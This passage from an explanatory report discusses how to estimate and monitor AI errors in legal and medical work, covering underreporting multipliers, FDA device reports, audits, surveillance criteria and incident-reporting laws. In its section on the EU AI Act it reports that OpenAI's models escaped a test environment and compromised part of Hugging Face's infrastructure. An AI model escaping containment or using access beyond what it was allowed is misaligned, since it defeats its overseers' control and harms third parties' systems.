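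The inspector general of the US health department found a much lower figure for harm to hospital patients. According to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, staff often did not regard a missed event as harm or did not normally record events of that type. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that an earlier review had identified 299 harm events among 770 patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, who left hospital in October 2018. Hospitals answered questions about 266 of these events. Their systems had captured 94 (35%) and missed 49%. The inspector general could not tell whether they had captured the other 16%. The multiplier is therefore about 2 if the hospitals had captured all the unclear events, and 2.8 if they had captured none of them.

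The multiplier would be far higher for anyone who had only the regulators' records. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* covers reporting to regulators. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events, and Fierce Healthcare notes that they reported five. Dividing the 266 harm events by those five gives a multiplier of 53 for the same patients and harm.

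An earlier estimate was higher. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* notes that the inspector general's 2012 report found that hospitals missed 86%, a multiplier of about 7. Hospitals may have improved, but the two reports also measured different things. The earlier report, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (Levinson, 2012), looked at incident reports, while the newer study also counted harm found in other ways, such as medical record reviews.

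| Estimate | Events | Share found or recorded | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinstein | Income tax evasion, 1985 | 51% | 2.0 |
| HHS OIG | Harm in hospitals' own systems | 35% to 51% | 2.0 to 2.8 |
| Dyck and colleagues | Corporate misreporting | 33% | 3.0 |
| Levinson | Harm in hospitals' incident reports | 14% | 7 |
| Hazell and Shakir | Drug side effects | 6% (median) | 17 |

If a register listed 1,000 AI errors (an invented number), the total would be 2,000 with the lowest multiplier in the table and 17,000 with the highest. These studies don't show which is closer to the truth, because each multiplier applies to particular events recorded in a particular way.

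Hospital reviewers looked for harm, but most AI errors in signed notes harm nobody. The multiplier for court filings would be lower than 17 because a lawyer who finds an invented case can use it against the other side, whereas a doctor who suspects a side effect gains little by reporting it. The multiplier for omissions would be higher because few clients or patients know what their lawyer's or doctor's software left out. Without a measurement, nobody can tell whether a borrowed multiplier is too high or too low.

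Scaling up a register's count also scales up its false entries. If 200 of the 1,000 entries were human errors, a multiplier of 17 would turn them into 3,400 supposed AI errors.

### Reports about AI medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already receives reports from manufacturers, hospitals and others of malfunctions, injuries and deaths involving medical devices that use AI. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin et al., 2025) found 489 adverse events for 36 of the 691 devices it examined, and none on record for the other 655. Some of those 655 may be very safe or hardly used, but others may have made errors that went unreported. If software overlooks a tumour, the doctor may never learn of it, or may discover it a year later without connecting the delay to the software.

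*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) examined the FDA's database and judged it insufficient for assessing the safety of these devices. The database is better suited to parts that break than to models that gradually become less accurate as patients or equipment change.

The best-known increase in such reports concerns TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Acclarent, then owned by Johnson & Johnson, added AI to TruDi in 2021, according to a Reuters investigation published by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). TruDi had been on the market for about three years by then, and the FDA had received eight unconfirmed reports, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. Afterwards it received at least 100. According to the reports, at least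 ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, and most of these cases allegedly involved wrong information about an instrument's location. Two patients who had strokes are suing, and Acclarent denies their allegations.

Eight to 100 looks like a twelvefold rise, but the later period is longer. Eight reports in three years is about 2.7 a year, and 100 in roughly four years is 25 a year, so the annual number rose about ninefold. The number of reports depends on three things:

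reports = operations × events per operation × share of events reported

Only the middle term measures the device's safety. If surgeons used TruDi three times as often and people reported three times the share of events (invented figures), reports would rise ninefold with no change in safety. If the share reported had fallen instead, the device could have become more dangerous than the reports suggest.

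| Possible explanation | What would help to test it |
|---|---|
| The AI gave surgeons wrong information | Logs from the device, and a comparison of operations with and without the AI functions |
| Surgeons used the device more often | The number of operations each year |
| People reported a larger share of events, for example because of the lawsuits or a new owner's procedures | Whether reports about the owner's other devices rose too, and how long after each event people reported it |
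| Several people reported the same event | Matching reports by date, hospital and description |
| Other parts of the device changed at the same time | The hardware and software version in each report |
| Surgeons used it on more difficult patients, or relied on it too much | Patients' records and the surgeons' experience |
| The device was in use but did not cause the injury | An independent investigation of each case |

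Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024, favours the last explanation. It told Reuters that the reports show only that the system was in use when something went wrong, and that there is no credible evidence of a link to the AI. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the FDA also warns that reports often lack detail, can't establish blame on their own and sometimes describe the same incident more than once. The rise is a good reason to investigate TruDi, but it is not an estimate of how many errors the AI made.

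Reports about other devices have the same weakness. Tuoi Tre News gives a total of at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products. At least 115 of them mention software, algorithms or programming. The rest may concern broken hardware, or the person reporting may not have known that software was to blame. In at least 16 reports, people claimed that Medtronic heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed these reports and concluded that the device had missed only one such event.

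Scrutiny of AI devices can also weaken. In early 2025, about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in the FDA unit that helped assess these products lost their jobs or left, according to people who spoke to Reuters. A former reviewer said that with fewer resources, "things are more likely to be missed". If the number of recorded problems per device falls in the following years, analysts will need to know how much checking the remaining staff did before treating the fall as an improvement in safety.

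## Using the estimates to monitor safety incidents

Hospitals, courts and regulators need estimates of AI errors mainly to notice when errors become more common or more dangerous, and to respond. A total that is 30% too low every year can still show a trend, but even an accurate total may be useless for this purpose if it arrives two years late.

### Criteria from public health

Health agencies face a similar problem with diseases, because many sick people never see a doctor and doctors don't report every case. In 2001 the CDC, the US public health agency, published guidelines for evaluating the systems that collect such reports. Its criteria include sensitivity and predictive value positive. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the system records, which for a register of AI errors is p₁ × p₂ × p₃. Predictive value positive is the share of recorded cases that are real. In the earlier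 hypothetical register of 1,000 cases, where someone had admitted or established AI use in only 600, this share is between 60% and 100%. If it is low, investigators waste time on false alarms and may see an outbreak where there is none.

Timeliness is how quickly someone who can act on an event learns of it. CDC cites a study of shigellosis, a contagious bowel infection, in which officials typically learned of a case 11 days after the first symptoms. By then the patient could have infected others, who could have infected more people. Court registers are much slower. In *Prososki*, more than seven months passed between the faulty brief and the ruling that a register could record.

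The guidelines also call for a clear case definition and complete records. A simple test of completeness is the share of answers that are blank or "unknown". Courtready's list of Canadian decisions would score poorly, because in 54 of the first 111 decisions listed, the court did not identify the fake cases.

The table compares the methods on these criteria. The delays are rough guesses for a well-organised hospital or court.

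| Method | Covers errors nobody noticed? | Delay | False alarms | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register of reports | No | Days to months | Few, if someone checks each entry | Sometimes rich |
| Capture-recapture | Partly | As long as the slowest source takes | Usually inflate the total | None about the missing errors |
| Random audit | Yes | Weeks | Few, if experts recheck every flag | Good |
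| Comparison with the years before AI | Yes | Months | Largely cancel out | Little, because human and AI errors are mixed |
| Planted errors | Only through the catch rate | Days to weeks | Few | Good on the review, none on real errors |
| Survey | No | Months | Many, if the event is rare | Limited by memory |
| Change in scrutiny | Yes | Only when scrutiny changes | Few, if experts recheck every flag | Good |

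An incident register misses many incidents, but it is often the only one of these methods that can alert people to a new kind of failure within days of someone noticing it. An audit team that visits once a year can't do that, so a hospital needs both a register and audits.

### Why reports can rise while errors fall

According to the CDC, a system with low sensitivity can still show trends if its sensitivity stays reasonably constant. Quetelet assumed that the detection of crime was similarly constant. This assumption is hard to defend for AI errors because the people who look for them are still learning how to find them.

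In a hypothetical example, people report 100 AI errors in one year and 200 in the next. If they reported 10% of all errors in the first year and 25% in the second, the true number fell from 1,000 (100 / 0.10) to 800 (200 / 0.25), although someone who saw only the reports would think it had doubled.

The CDC lists common reasons for such a change in sensitivity, including greater awareness, new diagnostic tests and new ways of collecting reports. All three probably apply to court filings. Judges have learned to suspect AI when they can't find a case, companies now sell citation checkers, and several people have started registers. Epidemiologists investigating an apparent outbreak often try to rule out these explanations first.

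News reports seldom account for changes in AI use or in how readily people report incidents. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) said AI incidents appeared to be surging, based on an increase of almost 50% in the number in the OECD's database between April and October. As Mengesha and colleagues point out, that number, like the number of reports about TruDi, could have risen because people used AI more or reported incidents more readily.

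### What a small repeated audit adds

Suppose there were 10,000 documents a year, and the 1,000 errors of the first year and the 800 of the second were each in a different document. Auditors check a random 1,000 documents each year, and we assume for simplicity that they find every error in them.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 100 | 200 |
| Faulty documents in the sample | 100 | 80 |
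| Of these, already reported | 10 | 20 |
| Share reported | 10% | 25% |

On average, the court would find that the share of faulty documents someone had reported rose by 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11, so it would learn that reporting had improved. It would also find 20 fewer faulty documents in the sample, with a margin of about 24, so it could rule out a doubling of errors but could not be sure that errors had fallen. To establish that they had, it would need to check about 3,000 documents a year, which would give an expected fall of 60 with a margin of about 36.

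The audit has to stay the same from year to year. Auditors may become better at spotting errors, or switch to a new AI checker, and so find more errors in work of the same quality. One safeguard is to mix a fixed set of old documents into every round without telling the auditors. If they find 30 errors in the old set one year and 36 the next, their sensitivity has probably risen. A court that replaces its software can also run the new version on last year's sample.

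A court that can't afford an audit could at least ask people regularly about errors. CDC describes a Vermont system in which a health worker phoned a random sample of doctors' practices every week to ask about certain diseases. In Kentucky in 1983, actively seeking reports of hepatitis A cost about $4,300 in staff time and phone calls. It found nine cases that the health department would otherwise have missed, and treating those patients' contacts prevented an estimated seven more. A researcher could call a random sample of judges' offices each month. This would keep p₂ and p₃ high and fairly stable, but it would miss errors that the judges never noticed.

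### Separating more harm from more use

An audit measures the share of documents with errors, but the number of people harmed also depends on how many documents there are. Mengesha and colleagues therefore propose estimating use and harm separately for two periods and sorting the result into one of four categories.

| | Use is rising | Use is falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use is rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
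| Harm per use is falling | Mitigating | Receding |

Escalating harms require urgent action. Concentrating harms affect fewer people, but more severely or more often, so they require targeted protection. If the data are too poor to establish either trend, the harm is "unclassifiable", but officials at least learn what data to collect.

Mengesha and colleagues classified their case study of chatbots and self-harm as Mitigating, because the number of relevant conversations tripled while the rate of harmful responses fell. But when they allowed for the harm estimates being wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and the use estimates by a factor of 1.5, the probability of Mitigating was only 59%, against 10% for Escalating and 32% for unclassifiable. The label could also mislead a busy official, since the estimated number of harmful conversations still rose. Mengesha and colleagues say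 the category should always appear with the underlying estimates.

They argue that trends are more reliable than totals because a stable bias cancels out when the analyst compares two periods. This is right, but only if the bias is stable. In the example of the 100 and 200 reports, the number of documents stayed the same, so an analyst who relied on the reports would classify the errors as Escalating when they were receding. Mengesha and colleagues avoid this mistake by using incident databases only to set a minimum for the amount of harm. The main estimate then has to come from another source, and for professional work the best one would be a repeated audit.

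The framework also works poorly for deliberate harm. Cyberattacks and deepfake scams could not be classified, because attackers don't disclose their attempts and failed attacks go unreported. Because the framework compares only two periods, it would miss a sudden rise that reverses within one of them.

### Rare and severe incidents

These methods work best for errors that are frequent and individually minor, such as wrong page numbers or small omissions from notes. Nobody would investigate each one, and a sample contains enough of them to calculate a rate. Incidents that kill or seriously injure someone are hopefully much rarer, and if so, the methods fail because a sample would contain too few of them.

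Suppose a hospital's incident register contains 4 severe AI incidents and its legal department knows of 3. Chapman's formula gives these totals:

| Incidents on both lists | Known incidents | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 19 |
| 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 2 | 5 | about 6 |

One match more or fewer between the lists can change the estimate by as much as ten incidents. Careful matching helps only a little, because chance alone produces this much variation. If there were really 10 incidents and the two lists were independent, they would share no incidents 17% of the time, one 50% of the time and two 30% of the time. The hospital could not tell which of these had happened.

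Audits are also unlikely to find severe incidents. If one document in 100,000 leads to a severe incident, a random sample of 3,000 has a 3% chance of including even one. Trends are unreliable too. A rise from 4 severe incidents one year to 8 the next is weak evidence that the risk has increased, because with no change in the underlying risk, 12 incidents would split at least that unevenly between two years 39% of the time.

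For such incidents it makes more sense to find out why each one happened. *From Incidents to Insights* describes how a researcher studied the first fatal collision between a self-driving car and a pedestrian and identified 24 sources of risk, from the technology to the company's organisation and culture. The researcher could do this because transport investigators had published detailed reports, but most entries in the AI Incident Database have nothing comparable. When the database's editors began recording public responses from the companies involved, they found one for only 5.8% of new incidents. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents, much as the National Transportation Safety Board does for American aviation.

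Near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, provide more cases to learn from. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. It also cites an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. If an AI scribe writes a tenfold dose into a note and a pharmacist catches it, the hospital can learn almost as much as if the patient had received that dose.

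Turning such ratios into a multiplier would be a mistake, though, as would treating the number of near-miss reports as a measure of danger. A hospital whose staff trust the reporting system will report more near misses than one whose staff are afraid to report, and may well be safer.

### What current rules collect

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest reporting duty. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* lists what counts as serious: death, serious damage to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. An AI's citation of an invented court case would probably not qualify if a judge spots it before ruling, and neither would most errors in clinical notes.

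According to the law firm Abreu Advogados, the remaining provisions of the Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, and Article 73 appears to be among them. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk until 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The reporting duty will probably have little practical effect until those rules apply.

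The same regulation redirects reports to the EU's AI Office when one company develops both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system based on it. The office then passes the information on to a national authority. AI that assists courts and AI in regulated products are exceptions. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) asked for comments on the draft, and the law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026. Only the draft seems to be public so far.

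A separate article of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI informed the AI Office. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones.

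California's SB 53, a law from September 2025, is much narrower. Mengesha and colleagues explain that it applies only to a handful of developers of the most advanced models, and only to catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 2027. Wei and Heim note that SB 53 also creates a public hotline, and that China and South Korea have reporting duties too. The *Prososki* brief would not have been recorded under any of these laws.

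Estimating an error rate from such rules would take a denominator, an identifier that links reports of the same event, and a random audit, but none of the rules appears to require any of these. Article 72 of the AI Act, which requires providers to monitor how their systems perform after sale, comes closest to providing a denominator. Mengesha and colleagues note that the Act does not specify how to analyse the data. However, the 2026 regulation gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for the monitoring plans, and the template could easily include the number of times people used the system.

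The public databases don't share an identifier either. To combine three of them for *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) had to work out which records described the same event. They ended up with 9,001 incidents and could match 1,901 of these to the companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. For 865 of the matched incidents, the records didn't include the date the harm began, so they used the date under which a database had listed the incident.

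Another obstacle is that European companies report serious incidents to authorities and not to the public, as Allmendinger and colleagues point out, so outsiders can't compare these reports with the public databases. The AI Office could make the comparison, which might reveal whole categories of incident that companies don't report. In the securities filings, companies reported fewer than 2% of the matched incidents. Such filings are therefore nearly useless as a source, but the low rate isn't evidence of widespread lawbreaking, because American law requires companies to disclose only risks that matter to investors.

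### The case for and against mandatory reporting

Wei and Heim studied reporting systems in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. They describe seven choices designers must make: the purpose of the system, who reports to whom, which types of incident to include, whether to include near misses and hazards, whether reporting is compulsory, who may know the reporter's identity, and what happens after a report. They emphasise the system's purpose. A system can help an industry learn from mistakes or hold companies responsible for them, but it can rarely do both, because people who expect a fine will not volunteer information. They suggest that separate systems may be necessary.

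Supporters of mandatory reporting can point to its results in other fields. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers submit 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database because the law requires it. They also cite a study in which identity theft complaints fell by 10.1% on average after states required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. Allmendinger and colleagues note that injuries in American mines fell after operators had to disclose their safety records in financial filings. CSET found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare.

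Opponents worry mainly about cost and lawsuits. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, told Bloomberg Government that sweeping requirements would burden developers and might not produce useful information, and that reports could lead to litigation. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit that wants a national database, replied that a company that takes part and learns from incidents can later show a court that it acted reasonably. She may be right about careful companies, but Wei and Heim cite evidence that firms sometimes keep fewer records when they fear someone will use those records in court. They also describe how overlapping rules can accumulate, as in American cybersecurity, where 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements.

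A legal duty also doesn't guarantee reports. In the inspector general's study of hospital harm, hospitals reported only five of the 15 captured events that the rules required them to report. If hospitals underreport injuries to patients, a duty to report every wrong citation or missing sentence would probably produce a large but incomplete set of reports, mainly from the most conscientious firms.

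Thierer and Jeanmarie disagree less than it seems. He favours a focused approach to critical incidents. She would make reporting compulsory only for events with severe consequences, such as deaths, and voluntary for near misses and operational failures. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, recommend much the same division, with an anonymised voluntary database at NIST, the US standards agency. Several of them work for insurers, who would benefit from the data. As a precedent, they cite a project that pooled medical malpractice claims and used them to develop safer practices, and they credit it with helping to reduce deaths sharply.

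This division seems sensible for professional work too. Severe incidents are rare enough that someone can investigate each report, and failing to report a death is easier to prove than failing to report a typing error. For everyday errors, an audit of 1,000 documents would give a better estimate of the error rate than any reporting duty.

### How punishment and publicity change the numbers

Suppose staff notice 1,000 AI errors a year and report 400 of them. The hospital then begins to discipline people for errors they report. Staff become slightly more careful, so the number of noticed errors falls to 900, but they now report only 20% of them. Reports fall from 400 to 180, and management sees an improvement of 55% when the real one is 10%. (The numbers are invented.)

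The best-known solution is aviation's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets American pilots, air traffic controllers and others report safety problems. It is run by NASA rather than the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines. Wei and Heim explain that NASA removes identifying details and that, with some exceptions, the regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975, including information about hazards that was not available from any other source. In healthcare, 72% of physicians in one survey said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law kept the reports out of court.

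Copying the design doesn't always work. NASA also runs a confidential system for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, since they compete fiercely and already share little about their models. Hospitals and law firms may be better candidates because doctors and lawyers have their own professional confidentiality rules. An outside body could collect their reports, though even two million confidential reports do not provide an error rate.

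Organizations that publish error rates may also be tempted to improve them by changing the definition of an error. A hospital that publishes the share of AI notes with any error could switch to counting only "clinically significant" errors and report a large fall. In Fox and colleagues' test of AI scribes, the share of notes with an error ranged from 28% to 97% depending on the standard, so a new definition could easily change the published rate more than years of real improvement would.

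Companies have exploited definitions in this way before. Some American states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their reporting rules, and companies then failed to report breaches in which thieves had also stolen the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Wei and Heim also describe car manufacturers that avoided handing over documents about defects by denying that the defects were related to safety. One of them later recalled cars for the same defects.

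Pressure to disclose can also produce more text without more information. According to Allmendinger and colleagues, companies' warnings about cybersecurity risks used to be associated with later breaches. The association weakened after the regulator issued guidance in 2011, because companies began to include such warnings whether or not they were at particular risk.

Several measures would make these games harder. An outside body can set the definition and draw the audit sample. If the definition has to change, the hospital can publish one year's results under both the old and new definitions, as the American crime survey did with its questionnaires. Regulators can punish hospitals for failing to report a severe incident rather than for the incident itself. They can also avoid ranking hospitals by the number of errors reported, since that would penalise the hospitals that look hardest for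 errors.

### Which method to use, and what to publish

| Situation | Method | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are frequent and auditors can open the files | Random audit, repeated with the same rules | Auditors miss subtle errors |
| People made the same type of error before AI | The same check on old and new work | The rise may have other causes |
| Two or more people or teams check the same documents separately | Capture-recapture | Usually too low if all of them miss the same errors |
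| Someone reviews AI drafts before use | Planted errors | Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones |
| People notice errors but seldom report them | Confidential survey, or regular calls to a random sample of offices | Leaves out errors that nobody noticed |
| Checking suddenly becomes stricter | Comparison of errors found before and after | The work itself must be comparable |
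| Reports rise and nobody knows why | Small repeated audit, plus a record of how much checking people did | Too imprecise for modest changes |
| Incidents are rare and severe | Mandatory reports, investigations and near-miss reports | No reliable rate |
| Only a public register exists | Publish the count, labelled as incomplete | No borrowed multiplier |

Anyone who publishes an error rate or a trend should give at least the following information:

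1. what counts as one error, at which stage of the work, and which date places it in a period
2. the number of pieces of AI-assisted work in which an error could have occurred, and how anyone knows it
3. how many documents people checked, with what tools, and what has changed since the last period
4. one identifier per error, with a list of every source that found it (a hospital can use a random code to protect patients)
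5. how many entries rest on admitted or established AI use, how many on inference, and how many are of unknown origin
6. the sensitivity and specificity of the check, and how someone measured them
7. the margin of error from chance, and the results under other plausible assumptions
8. results under both definitions for at least one period, if the definition has changed

A register that can't supply the second item should publish counts and leave rates alone.
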